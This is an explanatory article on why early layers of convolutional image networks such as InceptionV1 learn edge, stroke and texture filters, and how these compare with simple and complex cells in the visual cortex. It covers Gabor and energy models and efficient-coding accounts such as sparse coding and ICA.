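# Early-layer features in convolutional image networks: why they are edges, strokes, contours and textures, and how they compare with the visual cortex

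## What it means for a network layer to respond to a pattern

DeepDream alters a photograph so that one chosen layer of an image-recognition network responds to it more strongly. Google engineers introduced the technique in a 2015 post, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The result depends heavily on the choice of layer. With an early layer, close to the input, the photograph stays recognisable but its surfaces fill with brush-like strokes, contour lines and small repeating ornament. With a later layer, animals and buildings appear. *Inceptionism* shows towers and pagodas rising along horizon lines, and birds and insects among leaves.

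Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of Google's notebook, runs DeepDream on a photograph of clouds, then repeats it on an earlier layer, inception_3b/5x5_reduce, with a comment that lower layers "enhance edges and textures". TensorFlow's official tutorial, *DeepDream*, uses a later network, InceptionV3, and likewise describes simple patterns from lower layers and more complex features, up to whole objects, from deeper ones.

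Two facts need explaining. Early layers hold strokes and contours, although a small pattern could be almost anything, and these patterns resemble the ones that best excite cells in the visual cortex, the part of the mammalian brain that processes signals from the eyes. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the Google network architecture behind DeepDream, in which training determines every filter and nobody specifies the patterns by hand. The paper compares this with an older vision system, inspired by a model of the primate visual cortex, that used a fixed set of striped edge filters.

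### Convolution

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. To apply a filter, the layer places it over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product of the filter and the patch of the image it covers. The layer then shifts the filter and repeats this until it has covered the whole image.

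Each sum becomes an activation after one further step, described below, and the activations from all positions form a new grid. One filter applied at every position makes up one unit of the layer. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that the operation is strictly cross-correlation, because true convolution flips the filter first. The distinction has no practical effect, since training with true convolution would just produce the flipped filter.

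Take a 3 by 3 filter whose three rows are all −1, 0, 1. It subtracts the left column of a patch from the right column. Let 0 stand for dark and 10 for bright, and ignore colour:

| Patch | Rows of the patch | Sum for each row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, dark on the left | 0 10 10 / 0 10 10 / 0 10 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 |
| The same patch rotated by 90 degrees | 0 0 0 / 10 10 10 / 10 10 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
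| Flat bright patch | 10 10 10 / 10 10 10 / 10 10 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | 10 10 0 / 10 10 0 / 10 10 0 | −10, −10, −10 | −30 |

The flat patch gives zero at any brightness because the weights add up to zero. The rotated patch gives zero because the left and right ends of each row are equal, however sharp the edge between the rows. So the filter responds only to edges near one angle. Dive into Deep Learning runs the same test with a smaller filter, the two weights 1 and −1, on a picture of a vertical black band on white. The output is 1 along one side of the band, −1 along the other and 0 everywhere else. When the band is horizontal, the whole output is 0.

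A real network differs from this example in two ways. First, a filter always extends through the full depth of its input (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025, *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture), so a 7 by 7 filter on a colour image has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights and can respond to a change from blue to yellow as readily as to a change from dark to light. Second, the layer adds a constant, called the bias, to each sum. With a bias of −5, the strong edge in the table would score 25, and a very faint edge, with a step of 1 instead of 10, would score −2.

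The weights in the example are hand-picked, but a network starts with random ones. During training, the network classifies labelled photographs, and an algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over millions of photographs.

Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the principle with its two-weight filter. After ten adjustments from a random start, the weights were 1.04 and −0.93, close to the intended 1 and −1. But the training target in that exercise was the finished edge map. An image classifier's only target is a category for the whole photograph, such as a breed of dog, so why it develops edge filters still needs explaining.

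### ReLU, pooling and stride

The sum then passes through a rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the table, 30 stays 30 and −30 becomes 0. The unit therefore outputs 0 for an edge with its bright side on the left, and the layer needs a second filter, with the signs reversed, to detect that edge.

Without the rectifier or something like it, adding layers would be useless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Twenty filters in succession would amount to one larger filter. With a rectifier between layers, a later unit can combine "an edge here" with "an edge there" in ways that no single filter could reproduce.

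Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. If three neighbouring activations of the edge unit are 0, 30 and 0, the pooled value is 30, and it remains 30 if the edge moves one position to either side. Pooling thus preserves the presence of an edge in the neighbourhood but discards its exact position.

Stride is the distance the filter or pooling window moves between positions. A stride of 2 skips every other position, which halves the grid's height and width. In Szegedy and colleagues' network, strides of 2 reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 112 by 112, then 56 by 56, then 28 by 28, all within the layers discussed here.

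### The first five layers of InceptionV1

That network, which its makers named GoogLeNet and others later renamed InceptionV1, has 22 layers with weights and sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. Li and colleagues say that convolutional networks like it dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and that transformers, a different architecture, have taken over since 2021. InceptionV1 still matters here because DeepDream ran on it and because it is the subject of the most detailed studies of early layers.

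Those studies and the original DeepDream code used separately trained copies of the network. Google's second notebook, which izgzhen (2018) copied as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, warns that its results can differ from the original's for that reason. The layers it calls mixed3a and mixed3b are named inception_3a and inception_3b in the original.

The table below lists the first five layers and the pooling steps between them. The last column gives the width of the receptive field, the square region of the image that can affect a unit at one position.

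| Step | Filter or window | Stride | Units | Output grid | Receptive field, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 2 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| max pooling | 3×3 | 2 | | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 1 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| max pooling | 3×3 | 2 | | 28×28 | 27 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 1 | 256 | 28×28 | up to 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 1 | 480 | 28×28 | up to 91 |

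The units add up to 1,056. From conv2d1 onwards, the filters take activations from earlier layers as input instead of pixels. A 1 by 1 filter in conv2d1 has 64 weights, one for each unit of conv2d0, and mixes their activations at a single position. A 3 by 3 filter in conv2d2 has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and responds to a spatial arrangement of earlier activations.

The two "mixed" layers are Inception modules, which give the network its name. Each module runs filters of several sizes and a pooling branch in parallel on the same input, then stacks the results. In mixed3a, 64 units come from 1×1 filters, 128 from 3×3, 32 from 5×5 and 32 from pooling. The larger filters take a lot of computation, so the module first condenses their input with a small number of 1×1 filters. Szegedy and colleagues call this step a reduction, and the 1,056 units do not include its filters. The layer in the cloud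 example, inception_3b/5x5_reduce, is a reduction layer with 32 filters that condense the output of mixed3a.

### How much of the picture reaches one unit

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of the receptive field after *L* steps, where *k* is the width of the filter or window at each step and *s* its stride:

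*r* = 1 + Σ (*k*ₗ − 1) × (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁), summed over *l* from 1 to *L*

Each step adds its width minus one, multiplied by the spacing in pixels between neighbouring positions in its input. The calculation for InceptionV1 follows.

1. conv2d0 covers 7 pixels. Its stride of 2 puts neighbouring outputs 2 pixels apart.
2. The first pooling window is 3 wide and adds 2 × 2 = 4, which makes 11. Neighbours are now 4 pixels apart.
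3. conv2d1 is 1 wide and adds nothing.
4. conv2d2 adds 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 19.
5. The second pooling window adds another 8, which makes 27, and neighbours are now 8 pixels apart.
6. The 5×5 filters of mixed3a add 4 × 8 = 32, which makes 59.
7. The 5×5 filters of mixed3b add 32 more, which makes 91.

These last two figures apply only to the widest branch. A unit with a 1×1 filter still has a receptive field of 27 pixels in mixed3a and 59 in mixed3b. The reduction layer from the cloud example also has a receptive field of 59 pixels, about 6% of the photograph's full width of 1,024 pixels.

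Even these numbers overstate how much of the image affects an early unit, because the pixels in a receptive field do not count equally. Two successive filters, each 3 pixels wide, together span 5 pixels, but the middle pixel reaches the output by three routes, its neighbours by two and the outermost pixels by one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the full one.

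A unit in conv2d0 therefore receives about a thousandth of the area of a 224-pixel picture, and a unit in conv2d2 less than a hundredth. If a dog fills the frame, each of these units receives only a bit of outline or some fur. By mixed3b, the widest field covers about a sixth of the picture, so a small object can fit inside, and a few units there do respond to very small heads. In deep layers, the field can be larger than the whole picture. Araujo and colleagues calculated a field of 699 pixels for the final layer of Inception v2, the successor network, about three times the width of a 224-pixel picture.

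Receptive field size explains why early-layer DeepDream images contain no animals or buildings, but not why they contain strokes. The 147 weights of a conv2d0 filter could in principle form any small pattern, including random speckle, and a network of speckle filters would have the same receptive fields.

### Words for patterns

Comparing units with brain cells requires a few terms, which are easiest to define using a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes.

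Orientation is the angle at which the stripes (or a single edge) run. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance, so fine stripes have a high spatial frequency and broad or blurred ones a low one. The −1, 0, 1 filter's response also depends on spatial frequency. It reaches 30 for vertical stripes two pixels wide, but is 0 at every position for stripes one pixel wide, because the two columns the filter compares are then always equal.

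Phase is where the light and dark bands fall within the receptive field. As the two-pixel stripes shift sideways one pixel at a time, the example unit's output after the rectifier is 30, 30, 0, 0, and then the sequence repeats. The stripes' orientation and frequency stay the same, so the change in phase alone takes the unit from its full response to none.

A texture is a pattern whose local statistics stay the same from place to place, as in gravel, fur or woven cloth. Any patch of gravel looks much like any other, and rearranging the stones doesn't change that. A face is not a texture, because its parts must be in a particular arrangement, with the eyes above the mouth.

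A tuning curve plots response against one property of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. For the example filter and an edge with its dark side on the left, the response is 30 when the edge is vertical, 20 when it is tilted by 45 degrees so that the dark part fills only the upper left corner, and 0 when it is horizontal. The other properties must stay fixed because a vertical edge with two-thirds of the contrast also produces a response of 20, so a single activation cannot distinguish a tilted edge from a faint one. Physiologists face the same ambiguity with a living cell and draw the same kind of curve, with firing rate in place of activation.

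## 1959 to 1990: edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex and their mathematical description

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, physiologists at Johns Hopkins University, were trying to find out what makes a cell in a cat's visual cortex fire. Signals leave the eye through retinal ganglion cells, pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate body, and reach the cortex at V1, called the striate cortex in papers of the time. In his Nobel lecture, Hubel traced the plan to Stephen Kuffler, who had described two types of retinal ganglion cell. An on-centre cell fires more when light falls on a small disc of the retina and less when light falls on the ring around it. An off-centre cell does the reverse. These regions are round, so neither type of cell has a preferred orientation.

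Kuffler's spots of light had little effect on cells in the cortex. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that Hubel and Wiesel had been recording from one cell for several hours when they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot.

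### Spots, slits and edges

In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) described recordings from single cells in 24 cats. They anaesthetised each animal, immobilised its eyes with a muscle relaxant, and advanced a sharpened tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the impulses of a single cell. Then they shone small spots of light on the retina, or projected them onto a screen in front of the cat, and marked where the light raised or lowered the cell's firing rate. They studied 45 of several hundred cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

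One of these cells shows why spots had worked so badly. A 1-degree spot of light (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length) at the centre of the receptive field produced a weak response, and an 8-degree spot covering the whole field produced none. A slit of light 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long produced a strong response when it was vertical and none when it was horizontal.

The field consisted of a long vertical strip where light excited the cell, with an inhibitory region on either side. Light anywhere in the strip added to the response, and light on the flanks cancelled it. A vertical slit of light filled the strip and missed the flanks, while a horizontal one covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks. The −1, 0, 1 filter works the same way, with positive weights for excitatory regions and negative weights for inhibitory ones, although Hubel and Wiesel mapped the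 regions without assigning numbers to them.

### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded 303 cells in 40 more cats and classed 233 of them as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight, parallel boundaries, and a map of these regions is enough to predict roughly how the cell will respond to any shape. Many of the fields had a narrow centre between two flanks. For these cells, tilting a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from the best orientation usually greatly weakened or abolished the response. In 17 other cells, the field had just two regions side by side, and the best stimulus was an edge lying exactly along the boundary. No preferred orientation was more common than the others.

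The remaining 70 cells were complex. They were just as selective for orientation, but they responded to a stimulus almost anywhere in the field, and maps made with small spots did not predict their behaviour. One cell responded to a vertical edge at any position across about 16 degrees. Another responded only weakly to projected shapes but fired vigorously when the experimenters put a strip of black tape against the bright screen. It responded to the tape anywhere in its 5-degree field, as long as the tape was within 10 degrees of horizontal.

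The 16-degree cell fired when an edge with its bright side on the left appeared, but for the mirror image it fired only when the light went off. So Hubel and Wiesel's definition of a complex cell depended on tolerance of position. The later definition, indifference to phase, is stricter because reversing light and dark also changes the phase.

### Hubel and Wiesel's wiring proposal

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the cortex builds these fields in two steps. In the first, several on-centre cells of the geniculate body with their centres in a row all excite one cortical cell. This would give the cortical cell a long excitatory strip, making it a simple cell. In the second, several simple cells with the same orientation but staggered positions all excite one complex cell. An edge anywhere in the area they jointly cover would activate some of the simple cells, making the complex cell fire.

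They called both schemes tentative. They had inferred the connections indirectly, from the receptive fields and the layout of the cortex. Cells with the same preferred orientation lie together in columns running from the surface to the white matter, so the cells that the schemes connect are neighbours.

They also suggested a purpose for the second step. A complex cell is less selective than the simple cells that supposedly feed it, because it discards exact position. A later cell that combined the outputs of several complex cells could respond to a particular shape anywhere within a fairly wide area. Otherwise the brain might need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position on the retina.

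In *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) found the same types of cell in the visual cortex of macaques and spider monkeys, with smaller fields and sharper orientation tuning. Of 272 macaque cells, 177 were complex and 25 were simple. Another 53 were cells they called hypercomplex, which responded to a line only if it ended within or near the field. The low count of simple cells is probably due more to the recording method than to the monkeys' cortex. Hubel and Wiesel thought that most simple cells were small and difficult to isolate, and some of their electrode tracks stopped short of the layers where simple cells are most common.

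Six of the 25 simple cells and about 7% of the complex cells had clear colour preferences, fewer than they had expected in an animal with good colour vision. By then they called the hierarchy from geniculate to simple to complex to hypercomplex cells "possibly over-simplified".

### The Gabor function

A map of excitatory and inhibitory regions predicts which stimulus is best, but not how much weaker the response to another one will be. That takes a formula for the weights. The usual choice bears the name of Dennis Gabor, who published work on the theory of communication in 1946, and it multiplies a pattern of stripes by a bell curve, so that the stripes fade out from the centre. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, use this version:

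*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*′² + *y*′²) / 2σ²) × cos(ω*x*′ + ψ)

where *x*′ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y*′ = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ

- *x* and *y* give the position relative to the centre of the field, and *x*′ and *y*′ give the same position on axes turned by the angle θ.
- θ sets the orientation. The stripes run at right angles to the *x*′ axis, so θ = 0 makes them vertical.
- ω sets the spatial frequency. One light-dark cycle is 2π/ω pixels wide.
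- ψ sets the phase, that is, where the stripes fall under the bell curve.
- σ sets the width of the bell curve. At a distance of σ from the centre, its height is 61% of the maximum.

A common extension adds an aspect ratio, which stretches the bell curve along the stripes and so produces the elongated fields that Hubel and Wiesel drew.

The table gives the weights along the middle row of the filter (*y* = 0) for two phases, with θ = 0, σ = 4 pixels and ω = π/4. This value of ω makes the stripes repeat every 8 pixels.

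| *x*, pixels | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Weight, ψ = 0 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Weight, ψ = −π/2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |

Four pixels above or below this row, every weight is 61% of the value shown. With ψ = 0, the filter has a positive centre between two negative flanks and responds best to a bright vertical line. With ψ = −π/2, it is negative on the left and positive on the right, and responds best to a vertical edge that is bright on the right. Changing only the phase therefore turns one of Hubel and Wiesel's main types of simple field into another. In both filters the positive and negative weights almost cancel, so uniform lighting produces almost no response, as in the cat's simple cells.

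John Daugman had extended the function to two dimensions. In his version, the same few numbers determine both the map of a cell's receptive field and the cell's response to stripes of every orientation and spatial frequency. Jones and Palmer (1987) therefore tested the function on simple cells in the cat by measuring both. For the stripes, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, showed drifting gratings to 36 simple cells, choosing orientation and spatial frequency in random order from a 16 by 16 grid of combinations.

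Jones and Palmer concluded that the Gabor function is a "useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of simple receptive fields. They also found that phases were spread uniformly across the cells, so pure line detectors and pure edge detectors are two points on a continuous range, and cells in between are just as common.

The Gabor function describes only where a cell is sensitive, not the rest of its behaviour. The review *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (Strisciuglio, 2021) names two properties of simple cells that Gabor models do not reproduce. The width of a real cell's orientation tuning stays roughly constant as contrast changes, and stripes at one angle can suppress the response to stripes at another. A weighted sum cannot produce this suppression, because adding stripes that score zero on their own leaves the total unchanged.

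### The energy model

A single Gabor filter cannot behave like a complex cell, because the filter's response depends on phase. In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) squared the outputs of two filters and added them. The two filters form a quadrature pair, meaning they are identical except for a phase difference of a quarter of a cycle, like the two in the table above. Adelson and Bergen were modelling human motion perception, so their filters respond to patterns in space and time together, but the same calculation applied to still images became the classical model of a complex cell.

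To see why this removes phase, show both filters a grating with their own orientation and frequency, shifted sideways by a phase φ. By a standard identity, the shifted grating is a mixture of a cosine grating and a sine grating:

cos(ω*x* − φ) = cos φ × cos(ω*x*) + sin φ × sin(ω*x*)

The filter with ψ = 0 is symmetrical, so the sine grating's contributions from left and right cancel, and the filter picks up only the cosine part. The filter with ψ = −π/2 picks up only the sine part. If *A* is the strongest response that either filter gives to this grating, their outputs are *A* cos φ and *A* sin φ. Then:

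(*A* cos φ)² + (*A* sin φ)² = *A*² × (cos² φ + sin² φ) = *A*²

The phase φ has dropped out, because cos² φ + sin² φ is 1 for every angle. With *A* = 10:

| Phase of the grating | First filter | Second filter | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 45° | 7.1 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 180° | −10 | 0 | 100 |

The output still depends on orientation, spatial frequency and contrast, because all three change *A*. A cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so a biological version needs two simple cells with opposite signs for each filter, or four in all. Max pooling, which takes the largest of the four outputs, would give 10 at a phase of 0° but only 7.1 at 45°, so it only partly removes the dependence on phase.

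Like Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, the model combines cells that prefer stripes of the same orientation but in different positions. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992) compared the model with direction-selective complex cells in the cat and thought neurons could plausibly implement it.

### Cells that change with contrast

Physiologists now usually classify cells as simple or complex by showing them a drifting grating. A simple cell fires in bursts, once per cycle, as the bright bands cross its excitatory region, while a complex cell fires more or less steadily. The ratio F₁/F₀ measures this difference, where F₁ is the size of the once-per-cycle modulation and F₀ is the mean firing rate above the resting level. Cells with a ratio above 1 count as simple and those below 1 as complex.

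The ratio depends on contrast. *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex* (Yunzab, Cloherty and Ibbotson, 2019) analyzes recordings from three species with the same method and compares each cell's ratio at high contrast with its ratio at the lowest contrast that still produced a response.

| Species | Complex cells | Cells with a higher ratio at low contrast | Share |
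|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 63 | 13 | 21% |
| Cat | 365 | 114 | 31% |
| Macaque | 105 | 46 | 44% |

Part of such a rise is a statistical artefact, because a few impulses will look uneven by chance. Yunzab and colleagues simulated this effect and counted only cells whose rise exceeded it. Among those cells, the average rise beyond the chance effect was 0.34 in mice and 0.76 in cats, which is large on a scale where 1 separates the two classes. Simple cells showed no consistent change.

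The energy model cannot produce this result, because lowering the contrast makes *A* smaller but leaves the output flat across phase. For a substantial minority of cells, then, the label "complex" applies only at high contrast. The differences between species are less certain, because the macaque, cat and mouse experiments used different anaesthetics, which could have affected the percentages.

### The neocognitron and LeCun's networks

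Kunihiko Fukushima turned the two-step scheme into a working pattern recogniser, the neocognitron, published in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. It alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. Each S-cell detects a local feature, and each C-cell responds if a feature appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood. The S-cells in a group all apply the same weights, each at a different position. After several such pairs of layers, the network can recognise a handwritten character even when it is shifted or somewhat distorted, much as Hubel and Wiesel had speculated for the brain.

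Fukushima designed the filters of his 1969 network by hand, but his later neocognitron learned its filters from unlabelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues kept the local receptive fields and repeated filters but trained all the weights together to reduce errors in classifying handwritten digits from postal codes. Their 1990 network also had layers that pooled neighbouring activations by averaging them. InceptionV1 has the same basic plan with many more layers.

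The wiring plan of convolutional networks came from biology, with some idealisation. Hubel and Wiesel found that the cortex represents each part of the visual field in many columns, one for each orientation, but a brain has no known way to copy one set of weights exactly to every position, as these networks do. The filters came from training, and the plan does not require them to be edge detectors.

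Designers build small receptive fields and tolerance of small shifts into convolutional networks, so these properties are weak evidence that the networks resemble the cortex. Orientation-selective filters are stronger evidence if they emerge from training, and so are units whose responses depend less on phase than pooling alone would explain.

Filters that a designer builds in provide no evidence of this kind. Alekseev and Bobe forced every first-layer filter of AlexNet, a 2012 image network, to be a Gabor function and let training adjust only its parameters, so the first layer would have resembled V1 whatever the training images contained. After 90 passes through the ImageNet photographs, this version classified 56.0% of test images correctly, against 56.7% for the ordinary version, whose filters could take any shape.

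## 1987 to 1998: why photographs of the world favour edge filters

By 1987 physiologists knew which patterns excite simple cells, and the Gabor function described those patterns well, but this did not explain why the cortex would favour them. One answer starts from the regularities in images. Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems use regularities in their input to encode it efficiently.

Suppose that two neighbouring pixels are each black or white equally often, and always match. Reporting them separately takes two bits. Reporting their average and their difference takes only one, because the difference is always zero. The entropy of an output is the average number of bits needed to report it, and Barlow called a code that minimises the sum of its outputs' entropies a minimum-entropy code. Olshausen and Field (1996) explain in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by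 learning a sparse code* that this sum is lowest when the outputs are statistically independent, so that no output gives any information about another.

The best code therefore depends on what images are like. In 1987 the psychologist David Field related the statistics of natural images, including the power at each spatial frequency, to the responses of cortical cells. Any image is a sum of sine-wave gratings, and the power of a grating is the square of its amplitude. In photographs, power falls with spatial frequency *f* roughly as 1/*f*^α, with α about 2, so doubling the frequency divides the power by about four. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a steeper fall for ImageNet, with α = 2.46. Most of the variation in a photograph is thus broad and blurry, and edges account for little of it.

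### Why correlations between pairs of pixels give sine waves

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images. The first component is the unit-length pattern *w* whose dot product with the image patches has the largest variance. Each later component is chosen the same way from the patterns at right angles to all the earlier ones.

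This variance depends only on the covariance matrix *C*, whose entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the average product of pixels *i* and *j* after subtracting the mean. The components are the patterns *w* that *C* only rescales, so *Cw* = λ*w*, where λ is the variance along *w*.

Now assume that the statistics of photographs are the same everywhere. Then *C*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the pixels, and we can write it as *c*(*i* − *j*), where *c*(*d*) = *c*(−*d*). To keep the algebra short, take a single row of pixels whose ends join up, and try the pattern *w*ⱼ = cos(ω*j*), with a whole number of cycles in the row. Substituting *d* = *i* − *j*, entry *i* of *Cw* is:

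Σ *c*(*d*) cos(ω(*i* − *d*)) = cos(ω*i*) × Σ *c*(*d*) cos(ω*d*) + sin(ω*i*) × Σ *c*(*d*) sin(ω*d*)

The last sum is zero because *c* is the same for *d* and −*d* while the sine changes sign. This leaves cos(ω*i*) times a constant, so the cosine wave is a component, and the same steps work for a sine wave. The argument does not depend on the specific values of *c*, which only determine the order of the components, since λ is the power at frequency ω. In photographs, the broadest waves come first. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) give the general form of this result in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*.

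A sine wave extends across the whole image, so PCA cannot produce a small receptive field. This result is approximate for real patches because they have borders. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 components of 8 by 8 patches from natural scenes, and the components were still not localised. Most looked like no known cortical receptive field. The first few appeared oriented only because they consisted of a few low-frequency waves. Noise with the same power spectrum and random phases gave components that looked identical.

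A sharp edge forms where waves of every frequency line up in phase, and the covariance contains no information about that alignment. Ricci and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of a bird and a snake. An image that combines the bird's phases with the snake's amplitudes looks like a noisy bird.

In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) synthesised two images from the statistics of a picture of squiggly lines. The first matched the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and it contained no lines. The second matched the joint statistics of whole 3 by 3 blocks, and it did contain lines.

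### One edge, two codes

A 16 by 16 patch with a vertical edge might have 11 dark columns (0) followed by five bright ones (10). All the rows are the same, so the table shows how to build just one of them from a uniform level and four step filters. Each filter has −1 in its left half and +1 in its right half.

| Pattern | Pixels with −1 | Pixels with +1 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform level | | 1 to 16 | 3.125 |
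| Step, 16 wide | 1 to 8 | 9 to 16 | 3.125 |
| Step, 8 wide | 9 to 12 | 13 to 16 | 3.75 |
| Step, 4 wide | 9 and 10 | 11 and 12 | 2.5 |
| Step, 2 wide | 11 | 12 | 5 |

At pixel 11, the patterns add up to 3.125 + 3.125 − 3.75 + 2.5 − 5 = 0. At pixel 12, the last sign flips and the sum is 10. The full set, known as Haar wavelets, has 16 patterns, but the other 11 have coefficients of zero because each lies entirely on one side of the edge.

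Sixteen sine and cosine waves (counting the uniform level) can also build any row, but this row needs 15 of them. Keeping only the uniform level and the four strongest waves loses 13% of the row's variance and blurs the edge. Doubling the row to 32 pixels adds at most one pattern to the step code but roughly doubles the number of waves needed.

A smooth grating would reverse the comparison, because it needs only one wave but many steps. The local code therefore needs fewer components only if the world contains edges.

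### Sparse coding

Field had already shown that local filters at several scales represent natural images with few strong responses. He and Bruno Olshausen then asked whether an algorithm with no built-in information about edges would learn such filters if it only had to describe each image sparsely, using a few active elements out of many.

They modelled a patch *I* as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*ᵢ, and minimised this cost:

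*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σ *a*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + λ Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ/σᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. Alone, it would not favour any particular complete set, because 256 waves and 256 single pixels both reconstruct a 16 by 16 patch perfectly. The second term penalises activity. In it, σᵢ is the typical size of each coefficient, and λ now sets how much sparsity matters. One choice of *S* was the absolute value. With σᵢ = 1, a single coefficient of 10 then has a penalty of 10, while two coefficients of 7.1, which have about the same total power, have a combined penalty of 14.2. Two other choices of *S* gave similar results.

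Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise the cost function. After a batch of patches, it adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

The training patches came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Olshausen and Field first filtered the photographs to offset the fall in power at higher frequencies, because otherwise low frequencies would have dominated the error. They started 192 patterns at random values and stopped training after about 400,000 patches.

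The vast majority of the patterns became small, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies, like simple cells. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in the cortex, and they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2. φᵢ is the pattern a unit contributes to the image, not the one it responds to. Olshausen and Field therefore also mapped the units' responses to small spots, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done with cells, and found shapes very similar to φᵢ.

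Control experiments showed that the local, oriented edge filters come from the photographs, not from the algorithm alone. When trained on images made of a few random pixels, the algorithm learned single pixels, and when trained on sums of a few gratings, it learned gratings. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to analyse the insides of networks, descend from this method.

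It is less clear whether the cortex could run such an algorithm. Olshausen and Field thought that a network with local connections could implement it, but later critics objected that each synapse would need information about the receptive fields of many other neurons, often distant ones. The model also did not explain direction selectivity or complex cells.

### Independent component analysis

In their 1997 paper, *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters*, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski found similar filters by maximising independence instead of sparsity. Independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which removes everything PCA could use. It then searches for the patterns *w* whose dot products with the patches are least like a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that results from adding up many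 unrelated influences.

A common measure of this is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a zero-mean quantity divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. A filter that outputs 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability, has an excess kurtosis of 7. A fair coin flip between 1 and −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. According to *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), Gabor filters plausibly resemble the filter that usually outputs 0, because an image region contains few prominent oriented structures. Most of their outputs are therefore small, and a few, at edges, are large.

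In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025), Ricci, Bardone and Goldt ran both methods on 100,000 ImageNet patches. ICA found local, oriented filters like those in the first layer of AlexNet, while PCA found extended waves. The contrast was less clear in *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024), which used ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. PCA produced periodic patterns, as expected, but only some of the ICA features were localised.

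### Blobs, corners and crosses

In 2002, Dario Ringach measured simple cells in macaque V1 and found that some had blob-like receptive fields with little striping. The first sparse coding and ICA models did not produce these shapes, and an efficient-coding explanation of V1 has to account for them as well.

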